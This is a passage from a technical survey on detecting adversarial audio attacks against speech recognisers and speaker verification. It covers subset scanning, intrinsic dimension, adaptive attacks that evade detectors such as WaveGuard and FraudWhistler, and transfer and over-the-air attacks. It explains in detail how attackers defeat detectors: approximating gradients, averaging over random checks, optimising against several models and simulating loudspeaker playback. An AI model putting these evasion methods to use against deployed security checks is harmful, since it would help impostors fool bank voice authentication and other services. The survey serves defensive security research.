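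The inconsistency score is the highest value for any subset and any $\alpha$ up to 0.5. A layer with $J$ nodes has $2^J$ subsets, far too many to try. But for a given $\alpha$, the best subset always consists of exactly those nodes whose p-values are no higher than $\alpha$. The detector can therefore sort the p-values and check only the lowest one, the lowest two, the lowest three and so on. In these subsets $N_\alpha = N$, so the formula simplifies to

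$$F = \max_k\; k \ln\frac{1}{p_{(k)}}$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest p-value.

Suppose a layer has ten nodes, and five of them have p-values above 0.5 for both a genuine and an attacked recording. The other five might give these scores:

| Nodes in the subset | Genuine: highest p-value | Genuine: score | Attacked: highest p-value | Attacked: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
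| 2 | 0.17 | 3.5 | 0.02 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 4.0 | 0.03 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.35 | **4.2** | 0.04 | **12.9** |
| 5 | 0.44 | 4.1 | 0.30 | 6.0 |

The attacked recording scores 12.9 and the genuine one 4.2. If the ten nodes were independent, about one in ten genuine recordings would have at least one node with a p-value of 0.01 or lower, but fewer than one in 2,000 would have at least four nodes with p-values of 0.04 or lower. Nodes in a real network are strongly related, so the defender still has to find the normal range of $F$ from genuine recordings.

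Akinwande and colleagues tested four layers of two recognisers. They attacked DeepSpeech with the Carlini–Wagner method and Lingvo with a psychoacoustic attack. The AUCs, in the order in which the study lists the layers, were:

| Recogniser and speech | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech, Common Voice | 0.283 | 0.158 | 0.973 | 0.903 |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | 0.568 | 0.038 | 0.982 | 0.527 |
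| Lingvo, LibriSpeech | 0.755 | 0.491 | 0.571 | 0.479 |

The abstract's AUC of 0.98 is for the best layer. The p-values are low only for unusually high activations, which may explain the AUCs near zero. If an attack lowers activations in a layer, attacked recordings will look less extreme than genuine ones. A test for both high and low activations might detect the attack without the defender knowing whether it raises or lowers them, but the study does not include one.

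On Lingvo, a different layer worked best and the AUC fell to 0.755, making subset scanning much less effective there than WaveGuard was against the same type of attack. Subset scanning avoids the second transcription, but the defender has to store genuine activations for every layer it scans.

The Common Voice result may be partly due to differences other than the attack, because the genuine recordings came from the collection's training set and the attacked ones came from its test set. On LibriSpeech, both came from the same test set, and the AUC was just as high.

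### Local intrinsic dimension

Hidden activations can also be geometrically unusual. At each layer, a network represents a frame of speech as a list of numbers, 768 in the models described below, which defines a point in a space with that many dimensions. Frames of ordinary speech fill only a small part of this space because they vary in far fewer independent ways than the number of dimensions. A perturbation may push a frame away from this region in directions in which ordinary speech hardly varies.

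Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the points around a given frame vary in. On a flat surface, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of evenly spread points inside it. In three dimensions, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies the number by eight. The growth in the number of neighbours therefore reveals the dimension. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from a point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, from closest to farthest, the estimate is

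$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

The estimate is 1.9 for three neighbours at distances of 0.5, 0.7 and 1, and 12.8 for three at 0.9, 0.95 and 1. In the second case, the point has no close neighbours and all three are almost equally far away, which is typical of a point in a sparse, high-dimensional region.

Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) applied this to wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. Both models learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech, and developers can build recognisers on top of them. The researchers computed the dimension at each of the 12 layers for 918 LibriSpeech recordings.

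They made two kinds of untargeted PGD attack. One pushes the final layer's output as far as possible from its original value, and the other makes the correct transcript as improbable as possible. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise, the babble of many voices or a single competing talker to the same recordings. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, where the added sound has a tenth of the speech's amplitude, the average dimension rose by:

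| Added sound | WavLM | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the final layer | 6.71 | 2.70 |
| Attack on the transcript | 3.42 | 1.43 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Babble | 0.92 | 1.36 |
| Competing talker | 1.49 | 2.74 |

On WavLM, both attacks raised the dimension more than any ordinary noise did at all five strengths, from 0 to 40 decibels. On wav2vec 2.0, a competing talker raised it more than the attack on the transcript did at every strength except 0 decibels, where babble raised it more than that attack. Ordinary interference may have disturbed WavLM less because its training included overlapping speech, whereas wav2vec 2.0 was trained on clean speech.

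The Gaussian noise used for comparison did not always match the attacks in strength. The researchers rescaled the babble and competing speech to match each target, but the Gaussian noise had a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, which they reduced when the noise was too loud but did not increase when it was too quiet. The effects at 0 and 10 decibels were therefore almost identical, and at those levels the attacks were probably much louder than the noise.

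Even comparing attacks and noise at equal strength makes detection look easier than it would be in practice, where a defender has to separate faint attacks from loud noise. A competing talker at 10 decibels raised WavLM's average dimension by 2.98, while the fainter attack on the transcript, at 30 decibels, raised it by only 2.23. A threshold on the average dimension that let the noisy recording through would tend to miss the attack. At that strength, however, the attack added only 8 percentage points to the word error rate.

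The layer-by-layer pattern may separate the two better than the average, since attacks differed from noise most clearly in the early layers. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used this pattern in a classifier that takes the 12 dimensions of a recording and decides whether it contains an attack or ordinary noise. They trained it on adversarial recordings, so it is attack-dependent. Its AUCs were:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | WavLM, transcript attack | WavLM, final-layer attack | wav2vec 2.0, transcript attack | wav2vec 2.0, final-layer attack |
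|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 dB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 20 dB | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 30 dB | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 40 dB | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The two wav2vec 2.0 columns in the paper are probably swapped. In the classifier results, the transcript attack has a success rate of 100% at 10 decibels and the final-layer attack 33%. But in separate measurements at the same strength, the transcript attack adds 23 percentage points to the word error rate and the final-layer attack adds 90. If the columns are swapped, the transcript attack was harder to detect on both models, which would also match its smaller effect on the dimension.

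Many of the attacks that the classifier found hard to detect did little damage. The study counted an attack as successful if it raised the word error rate by at least 20 percentage points, to at least 30%. At 40 decibels, at most 3% succeeded. At 20 decibels, 28% of the transcript attacks on WavLM succeeded, and detecting 95% of all the attacks in that condition meant a false alarm rate of 20%, which is much too high for ordinary use.

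The researchers trained and tested a separate classifier for each strength, using the same type of attack for both. Their genuine recordings included no clean ones. An attack-independent version could fit a distribution to the 12 dimensions using clean and noisy genuine speech. The WavLM results make this worth trying, but we can't predict from the AUCs above how well it would work.

### Inconsistent layers in image recognition

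A more recent method learns how a network's layers normally relate to one another. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, assume that an attack causes large changes at only a few layers. Using only unattacked images, they train small networks to reconstruct the activity of earlier layers from that of the last hidden layer. If an attack causes a sudden change between two layers, the later activity no longer matches the earlier, and the reconstruction error rises.

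The score combines the size of the error with how strongly it is concentrated in a few layers, measured by entropy. This part of the detector needs only one run of the main network. The full detector needs several runs because it adds a second test, which slightly alters the image and compares the change in the output with the change in the hidden layers.

Yun and colleagues report strong detection on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but no experiments on speech. Their method builds on earlier findings that attacks on image classifiers leave the early layers largely intact but sharply change deeper ones. In the speech models WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, attacks were easiest to distinguish from noise in the early layers, so a speech version of the method would probably need to reconstruct those layers too.

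## When the attacker knows the check

Most of the attacks described so far were computed on the speech system alone. An adaptive attacker also has to get past the detector. Given a recording $x$, this attacker looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that meets two conditions:

$$f(x+\delta) = t \qquad \text{and} \qquad d(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

Here $f$ is the speech system, $t$ is the output the attacker wants, $d$ is the inconsistency score and $\tau$ is the detector's threshold. An ordinary attack only has to meet the first condition. Adding the second can't make the attack easier, but it may not make it harder. The check's value depends on how much larger it forces the perturbation to be.

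Suppose a verification system accepts similarity scores of 0.30 or more, and its detector flags recordings whose score changes by more than 0.10 under re-synthesis. The attacker can combine fragile changes, which raise the score by 0.05 per unit of size but disappear under re-synthesis, with durable changes, which survive it but raise the score by only 0.025 per unit. For simplicity, the total size of the perturbation is the sum of the two sizes, and re-synthesis doesn't change the unperturbed voice's score.

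| Impostor's own score | Changes used | Total size | Score $s$ | Score after re-synthesis $s'$ | Variation | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 fragile | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Passes |
| 0.05 | 5 fragile | 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Flags |
| 0.05 | 2 fragile, 6 durable | 8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Passes |

The first impostor already sounds somewhat like the customer, so an ordinary attack meets both conditions. The second impostor needs a perturbation 60% larger than an ordinary attack would. If people start to notice the noise at a size of 6, this impostor cannot pass both checks without noticeable noise. If changes that survive re-synthesis raised the score by only 0.01 per unit, the perturbation would need a size of 17. If no changes survived, no perturbation would be large enough.

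A test with ordinary attacks shows only whether they happen to meet the second condition, not how hard it would be for an attacker to meet it on purpose.

### What makes evasion possible

Most attack algorithms follow a gradient, so an adaptive attacker needs to know how small changes to the recording affect the detector. Some detectors make this difficult, for example by rounding each sample, so that most tiny changes leave the rounded value the same and the rest make it jump. Attackers can get around this by using a smooth approximation to find a direction and the real detector to check the result. If the detector uses random distortions, they can average over many random draws.

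A detector that only obstructs the gradient therefore gives little lasting protection. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an analysis of nine defences presented at a machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven of them seemed strong because their gradients were hard to follow, and adaptive attacks defeated all seven.

To evade a detector that compares outputs, a perturbation must also work after the distortion is applied or on the second model. An attack can evade a detector that makes a single measurement by leaving the measured property unchanged.

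*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes how an attacker can evade a detector for images of handwritten digits. The detector worked because pixels at the edge of a genuine image are almost always exactly zero, while ordinary attacks make them slightly positive. This difference was peculiar to the image collection and disappeared on colour photographs. An attack that leaves the edges unchanged passes the check. High-frequency energy in pauses may be a similar clue in speech, since an attack doesn't have to add noise there.

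Finally, the attacker may settle for a smaller effect. Perturbations that barely push an impostor over the acceptance threshold are hard to detect by score variation, but they are also more likely to fail. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, found a similar trade-off in language models that take audio as input, where stronger attacks were easier to detect.

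### WaveGuard's adaptive test

Hussain and colleagues tested WaveGuard against an attacker who knew everything about it, including the random numbers used in linear predictive coding (LPC). The attacker wanted DeepSpeech to transcribe both the recording and its distorted copy as a chosen command, so that WaveGuard would have no difference to flag.

The researchers first limited the change to any sample to 500 on a 16-bit scale. They raised the limit to 1,000 and then 4,000 for the two distortions that held up. In the table below, size is the average of the largest change to any sample, and loudness compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech.

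| Distortion | Size | Loudness | Exact command, recording | Exact command, distorted copy | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Down-sampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel spectrogram | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel spectrogram | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
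| Mel spectrogram | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| LPC | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

Filtering, quantisation and down-sampling had classified at least 95% of recordings correctly under ordinary targeted attacks, but they were useless against an attacker who knew the check. Evading the filter made the perturbation only about 1 decibel louder. Even when the attack evaded down-sampling, the perturbation was quieter relative to the recording than a quiet room's background noise is relative to a person talking.

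AUCs well below 0.5 mean that attacked recordings usually had more consistent transcripts than genuine ones. The attack had explicitly optimized the audio so that its transcripts before and after distortion would match, whereas distortion still changes an occasional letter in the transcript of genuine speech.

LPC and re-synthesis from a mel spectrogram were much harder to evade. Both keep only a compact description of the speech, so a perturbation survives only if it changes that description. To bring their AUCs down to chance or below, the attacker had to use perturbations 27 to 30 times as large as those needed without a detector. The peaks of these perturbations were roughly a sixth as high as those of the speech, so a listener would hear them.

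The AUC of 0.97 for the mel spectrogram at the lowest limit should be read with some care, because two thirds of those attacks failed to produce the exact command even before distortion. Still, none of the distorted copies produced the exact command at that limit or the next, so whenever the undistorted recording did, the two transcripts differed.

These figures also depend on how well the attack was optimised. Hussain and colleagues found that the simplest gradient approximation worked for quantisation and filtering but failed for the mel spectrogram and LPC. They had to build differentiable versions of both before they could break them. A better attack might succeed with less noise, so the sizes in the table are upper limits on the noise needed for evasion.

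Hussain and colleagues argue that speech recognisers are harder to attack through a distortion than image classifiers. An attacker needs only one label from an image classifier, but needs a recogniser to produce the right token at every step of the sentence, both before and after distortion. This argument seems sound for long commands but weaker for speaker verification, where the attacker only has to control one similarity score.

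### FraudWhistler and score variation

Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison of 15 distortions with attacks designed to keep their similarity scores after the distortion, using the same limit on perturbation size. The following table shows how much more some of the distortions lowered the scores of attacked recordings than those of genuine ones:

| Distortion | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
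|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Griffin–Lim re-synthesis | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Room echo | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Rounding of samples | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Compression | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| LPC | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Down-sampling | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 |

Negative values mean that distortion lowered the scores of attacked recordings less than those of genuine ones, so smoothing and down-sampling no longer gave any warning of an attack. Compression worked almost as well as white noise against ordinary attacks but lost nearly two thirds of its effect against adaptive ones, which a defender who compared distortions only on ordinary attacks would have missed.

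Wang and colleagues write that the adaptive attack greatly weakened every distortion except white noise, but in their own figures Griffin–Lim did better and LPC hardly changed. They had no differentiable version of either, so they used approximations. The simplest approximation also failed on these two kinds of distortion in the WaveGuard tests, so Griffin–Lim and LPC may seem strong only because the attack was weak.

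In the main test, the attacker knew FraudWhistler's design, settings and source of noise. The attacker tried to make the system recognize the chosen speaker in both the original recording and copies with all six distortions applied at once. They averaged over random draws for four of the distortions and approximated the gradient for rounding.

The attack succeeded more often as the researchers raised the limit on the perturbation's size from 0.001 to 0.10. When the success rate reached about 75%, the signal-to-noise ratio had dropped below 15 decibels, so the perturbation had more than a sixth of the speech's amplitude. The attack's formula left out the one-class SVM that makes the final decision, so an attacker who included it might do better.

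The paper's abstract gives a worst-case accuracy of 84% against an adaptive attacker, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 75%. The 84% figure depends on human listeners. Wang and colleagues played 60 attacked recordings to each of 31 volunteers and asked them whether each recording was genuine or adversarial. As the perturbation grew, the volunteers noticed more attacks and FraudWhistler stopped fewer. At the perturbation size where the two were equally accurate, both scored 84%, and the researchers reason that at any other size at least one of them would do at least that well.

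This count is generous because it assumes that someone listens to every recording for signs of an attack. A bank's automated telephone line has no such listener. The volunteers also apparently heard only attacked recordings, so a person who answered "adversarial" every time would have scored 100%. The study does not show how often they would have mistaken ordinary noise for an attack.

These experiments also provide some evidence that adaptive attackers can evade detectors that use score variation alone. The preliminary comparison measures the change in similarity score directly, and an adaptive attacker could remove or reverse the warning sign for several simple distortions. The diffusion-based check for deepfake detectors described earlier also uses score variation, and it flagged only about a third of attacks once the attacker had included it in the optimisation.

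The high detection rates given earlier for neural vocoders, neural codecs and learned masks were all measured against attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. These transforms may be harder to evade than smoothing because they rebuild speech or remove much of it, as WaveGuard's two best distortions do. However, neural vocoders and learned masks are neural networks, so an attacker can calculate gradients through them without the obstacle that rounding presents. The existing detection rates don't show which of these two differences would matter more.

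### Three precisions and output entropy

Pizarro and colleagues tested their precision check on 100 German recordings and three CTC recognisers. The attacker optimised each perturbation to produce the target sentence at all three numerical precisions. The word error rate between transcripts changes in jumps, so the attacker could not optimise it directly. This was unnecessary, because three transcripts that all match the target also match one another.

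Every attack produced the exact target sentence. The researchers also attacked the entropy check from *DistriBlock* and two combinations of the methods. One uses mean entropy and the disagreement between transcripts, and the other uses mean entropy at each of the three precisions. The ranges below cover the three recognisers.

| Detector | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Signal-to-noise ratio, adaptive attack |
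|---|---|---|---|
| Three precisions | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17.4–18.8 dB |
| Entropy | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 14.5–15.3 dB |
| Entropy and disagreement | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8.4–10.1 dB |
| Entropy at three precisions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −0.5–3.6 dB |

Ordinary attacks on the same recognisers had signal-to-noise ratios of 19.0 to 20.0 decibels, so defeating the precision check lowered the ratio by only 1.0 to 2.4 decibels. This fits the earlier finding that many attacks survive a change of precision without being designed to.

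The entropy detector was harder to evade and kept an AUC of about 0.7. A likely reason is that the attacker can no longer stop when the target is barely more probable than the alternatives. The perturbation must also make the recogniser confident, which takes more noise.

The combined detectors did not have higher AUCs against adaptive attacks than entropy alone, but they forced the attacks to be much louder. On one recogniser, the perturbation had to be slightly louder than the speech itself, measured as an average over short frames, to evade the entropy check at all three precisions. Yet the same detector's AUC was no better than chance, so it would have let many of these very noisy recordings through.

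Pizarro and colleagues conclude that the combination forces an attacker to choose between evading the detector and staying inaudible. That choice may be easier than the noise levels suggest, because they ran each adaptive attack for 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary attacks. An attacker with more time might find a quieter perturbation.

### Earlier failures on images

Researchers had already found similar problems with detectors for adversarial images. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors against three kinds of attacker: those who did not know about the detector, those who knew everything about it, and those who knew its design but not its exact settings or training data. Six of the detectors were much less effective than believed, even against attackers who did not know about them.

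When the attackers knew everything, all ten detectors failed. Five did not make attacks any harder. Three required slightly larger perturbations, and the other two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One of the detectors resembles those that look for unusual activity inside a recogniser. It estimates how common an image's values in the last hidden layer are among genuine images of the same class. On handwritten digits, evading it raised the average size of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing. On small colour photographs, ordinary attacks made the hidden values look more typical than those of the original image 80% of the time, so attackers usually didn't need to adapt to the detector.

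Keeping this detector's exact contents secret did not help. Attackers built their own version from the 5% of the training data the defender had not used, and could then evade the real detector with perturbations of the same size.

Another detector ran the network 30 times with randomly deactivated neurons and flagged images for which the predictions disagreed. It initially seemed to withstand an adaptive attack, still detecting 60% of attacked images. Carlini and Wagner traced this apparent robustness to their own attack formula, whose terms varied so much in scale that the optimisation could not balance them. They changed the formula and defeated this detector too.

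Defenders responded by running adaptive tests, but those tests were often too weak. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. The thirteen included a detector based on how stable predictions are under noise and a defence that combined models with different numerical precision. These two image defences used ideas similar to those behind FraudWhistler and the precision check.

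No single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. A detector that survives a standard attack program may therefore still fail against an attack designed for it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, researchers continued to propose and break defences into 2026. Adversarial training has held up best, but it works less well for large models and for kinds of attack left out of the training.

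### Why robust detection is difficult

Re-synthesis exposed many ordinary attacks that it could not repair, which suggests that detecting such attacks is much easier than giving the right answer despite them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that this advantage is limited when a detector has to withstand every attack up to a given size.

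The proof starts with a system that includes a detector and meets two requirements for a recording $x$:

- It gives the correct output for $x$ and does not flag it.
- For every altered version of $x$ within a distance $\epsilon$, it either gives the correct output or flags the recording.

Such a system can be turned into one that never refuses to answer and gives the correct output for perturbations up to $\epsilon/2$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and an attacker has changed each sample by at most 0.005. If the detector does not flag the attacked recording, the original system's output is already correct. If the detector flags it, the new system searches all recordings within 0.005 of the attacked one for any that the detector does not flag, and uses the original system's output for that recording.

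The search must succeed, because the original recording is within 0.005 of the attacked version and is not flagged. The search may find a different recording, but that one is also within 0.005 of the attacked version, and therefore within 0.01 of the original. The second requirement guarantees that the output for that recording is correct. If the original system meets both requirements for 90% of recordings, the new one gives the correct output for at least 90% of recordings under attacks of half the size.

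The proof uses the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so it works for any measure of distance that is a metric. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One image detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against perturbations of size 2.9, counting flagged attacks as successes. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 had claimed results that implied classifiers far better than any that existed. He attributes this mainly to evaluating detectors on fixed attacks and treating the results as if they covered all attacks.

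The theorem does not prove these claims false, because the new classifier has to search an enormous number of possible inputs, and no efficient way to do this is known for neural networks. Perhaps a very slow classifier could be much more robust than existing ones. Tramèr doubts it, because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power, but he presents this only as a reason for suspicion.

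The theorem has further limits when applied to speech. It fits speaker identification and single commands best, because each recording has one correct answer. It requires the detector to catch every wrong output, whereas a voice assistant mainly needs to stop harmful commands. Psychoacoustic attacks limit the perturbation according to how well the surrounding speech hides it, and that limit may not be a metric. A defender also needs error rates to apply the check, but many speech papers report only an AUC, and Tramèr could not derive a useful bound from that.

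Even so, the theorem is a reason to be sceptical of a detector that appears to stop almost every attack with a simple statistical test. If the claim held for all perturbations of that size, it would also imply a breakthrough in making the speech system itself robust.

### Random checks

A defender can randomly choose the distortion, its strength or the part of the recording to compare. The attacker then needs a perturbation that works for most of the possible choices. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists, among the lessons from Carlini and Wagner's work on detectors, that randomness can increase the size of the perturbation an attack needs.

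How much randomness helps depends on how different the choices are. Three numerical precisions are so similar that an attacker can cover all of them with little effort. Random cuts were also too easy to anticipate in the part-and-whole test, where a stronger attack evaded the detector with almost no extra noise. White noise did better in Wang and colleagues' comparison, even though the attack averaged over many draws. They suggest using cryptographic random numbers to make FraudWhistler's distortions unpredictable, but they did not test this. Those numbers would hide each choice, but an attacker who knows the range of choices could still average over it.

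Repeating a random check makes it harder to pass. If an attack has a 90% chance of passing each check, and the results are independent, it passes ten checks in a row only 35% of the time. But repetition also increases false alarms. A check with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 1% of genuine recordings over ten repetitions. In practice, results for the same recording are unlikely to be independent, which would reduce both effects.

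An attacker may also get more than one attempt. With a 35% chance of success each time, an attacker who tries five times would succeed at least once in about 88% of cases. Randomness is therefore more useful if the operator limits the number of attempts. Tramèr considers it an open question whether randomness can make models fundamentally more robust, partly because randomised defences are hard to evaluate.

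### Combined checks and the cost of evasion

Combining detectors should help most when evading one makes it harder to evade another. An attack that barely crosses a decision boundary can pass a score-variation check, but an output-entropy check may flag it because the recogniser's confidence is low. Raising that confidence may require a larger perturbation, which other detectors can find more easily. Combining two distortions that remove the same kind of detail adds little, because a perturbation that survives one will probably survive the other.

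The evidence for speech is encouraging but limited. In tests by Pizarro and colleagues, adding transcript disagreement to entropy forced the attacker to make the perturbation another 5 to 7 decibels louder. Against FraudWhistler, which combines six distortions, the attacker needed a clearly larger perturbation to succeed most of the time. Neither combination stopped an attacker who could make the perturbation large enough. Each extra check also adds false alarms unless the defender resets the threshold for the whole combination.

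How much a louder perturbation hinders an attacker depends on who can hear it. Someone who hides a command in a video has to worry about the people in the room. Noise 15 decibels below the speech could give the attack away, though listeners might take it for a poor recording and do nothing. An impostor who calls an automated bank line, or sends a file directly to a speech service, may have no human audience. A detector that only forces attacks to become audible protects these services much less. They could automatically reject very noisy recordings, but that would also turn away rightful users calling from noisy places.

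## Noise, replay and attacks made on another model

A detector can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. Its false alarm rate holds only for genuine speech that resembles the calibration recordings, so the rate may change when a customer uses a new headset. The detection rate may also change when an impostor plays an attack through a loudspeaker or computes it on a different verification system, because that rate holds only for attacks that resemble those in the test.

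Take again a system that accepts similarity scores of 0.30 or more and a detector that flags score variations above 0.10. With illustrative scores, five trials might go as follows:

| Recording | Score $s$ | After re-synthesis $s'$ | Variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightful user, usual microphone | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | Accepted |
| Rightful user, poor headset | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.14 | False alarm |
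| Attack made on this system | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Flagged |
| Same attack, played through a loudspeaker | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 | Impostor accepted |
| Attack made on another system | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.07 | Impostor accepted |

The last two attacks are weaker than the one the detector caught. They still pass the acceptance threshold, but they leave little for re-synthesis to undo.

### AdvSV 2.0

Studies of attacks played over the air are hard to compare because each uses its own setup. *FraudWhistler* tested attacks played in a 6 by 7 metre room, for example, while *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) describes playing attacks on speech recognisers to a phone half a metre away. *AdvSV* (2023) introduced a public collection of replayed attacks on speaker verification to make such research reproducible.

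In their 2025 study of over-the-air attacks, Wang and colleagues present a much larger version, AdvSV 2.0, with 629,735 attacked recordings totaling about 800 hours. They started from audiobooks read by 5,669 speakers and used targeted PGD attacks to make one speaker pass as another. They computed each attack either on one of four verification systems (ECAPA, RawNet, ResNet and XVector) or on three of them at once, keeping the fourth to test whether the attack transferred.

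They then played the attacks through three loudspeakers costing about $50 to $300 and recorded them with three phones costing about $310 to $900. They made the recordings in a soundproof studio, with the phone always 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. About 93% of the recordings in the collection have gone through a loudspeaker, and the other 45,352 are the original files.

### Attacks computed on another system

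Before playback, the attacks made each system accept the impostor at these rates:

| Attack computed on | RawNet | ECAPA | ResNet | XVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | 100% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 23.0% |
| ECAPA | 72.0% | 100% | 49.1% | 78.2% |
| ResNet | 36.9% | 41.8% | 100% | 62.4% |
| XVector | 51.1% | 56.7% | 45.1% | 100% |
| The three other systems together | 88.9% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 88.2% |

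An attacker with no access to a bank's system can improve the chance of fooling it by designing the attack against several public systems at once. Using three systems raised the success rate by 10 to 18 percentage points over the best single system.

The perturbations still depend heavily on the model they were computed on. In 2024, Joshi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of four speaker models an attack had been computed on, and it was right 72.28% of the time. A perturbation fitted so closely to one model will usually change another model's score less, so a detector that relies on the second model's score has a smaller change to detect.

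The LMD study shows how large this effect can be. Chen and colleagues computed attacks on one verification system and tried them on another, with the detector using the second system's scores. For 20-step BIM attacks against ECAPA-TDNN, the detectors' EERs were:

| Detector | Attack made on the defended system | Made on another system | Made on another system, successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
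| Parallel WaveGAN | 1.7% | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| LMD, nearly binary mask | 2.3% | 47.6% | 32.0% |
| LMD, soft mask | 3.0% | 40.0% | 22.0% |

Most of these transferred attacks failed, and a failed attack does no harm if the detector misses it, so the last column is the relevant one. The results there are still bad. They are based on few recordings, since at most 23% of the BIM attacks transferred at any strength, but an error rate ten times as high is hard to attribute to chance.

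Attacks transferred much more often in AdvSV 2.0 than in the LMD study, probably in part because they could be larger. Wang and colleagues also seem to have tested each attack against the same enrolled recording they used to compute it, whereas Chen and colleagues replaced that recording.

### What a loudspeaker does to a perturbation

A loudspeaker and a microphone each strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the room adds echo and noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted in *An Initial Investigation of Neural Replay Simulator for Over-the-Air Adversarial Perturbations* that few studies had examined attacks on speaker verification under these conditions.

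In AdvSV 2.0, playback did not, on average, weaken attacks computed on ECAPA, ResNet or XVector when they were used against the same system. But it cut the success rate of attacks computed on RawNet and used against RawNet from 100% to 33.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to RawNet learning its own features from the raw waveform, while the other three systems start from features modelled on human hearing, which playback disturbs less. This explanation is plausible, but RawNet is the only one of the four that works this way, so other differences between the systems could also account for the result.

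After playback through a loudspeaker, the attacks that worked best on RawNet were computed on other systems. Attacks from ECAPA succeeded in 59.4% of trials, and those from the three other systems together succeeded in 79.5%.

Attackers can also account for how playback changes a recording. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a recording will sound after passing through a given loudspeaker and phone. Their attack starts from the predicted playback of the impostor's speech. After each PGD step, it runs the result through the network again, and it stops only when the verification system would accept the predicted playback. This raised the success rate from 33.5% to 66.9% for attacks computed on RawNet and used against RawNet, and from 57.8% to 75.8% for attacks computed on the other three systems and used against ECAPA.

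A perturbation that still works after being played through a loudspeaker may well survive re-synthesis too, even though the attacker never considered a detector. This is a guess, because the study doesn't give separate detection rates for these attacks.

### Score variation on AdvSV 2.0

Wang and colleagues tested the Parallel WaveGAN detector on this collection, using ResNet for the similarity scores. Its EER was 19.8% and its AUC was 0.90. At the threshold they chose, it missed 30.0% of the attacked recordings and flagged 12.1% of the genuine ones. In the 2021 vocoder study, the same method had missed less than 3% of medium-strength attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

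They attribute the misses to the assumption that the attacker targets the same system the detector uses. Only about 48% of the collection's recordings come from attacks that had access to ResNet, which supports this explanation. PGD also stops here as soon as the source system accepts the impostor, so its attacks may exceed the threshold by less than the BIM attacks in the vocoder study did.

But the 30% probably overstates the danger, because many of the misses may be recordings that would not have fooled ResNet anyway. Based on the published success rates, roughly a third of the recordings in the collection would fail against ResNet, if the attacks prepared for playback transfer about as well as the others. A fairer test would count only attacks that ResNet accepted, as the LMD study did in its additional analysis.

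### How CODA-OCC works

Wang and colleagues propose CODA-OCC, a detector that looks for unusual activity inside wav2vec 2.0 instead of using similarity scores. It can therefore check a recording without knowing which verification system the attacker targeted.

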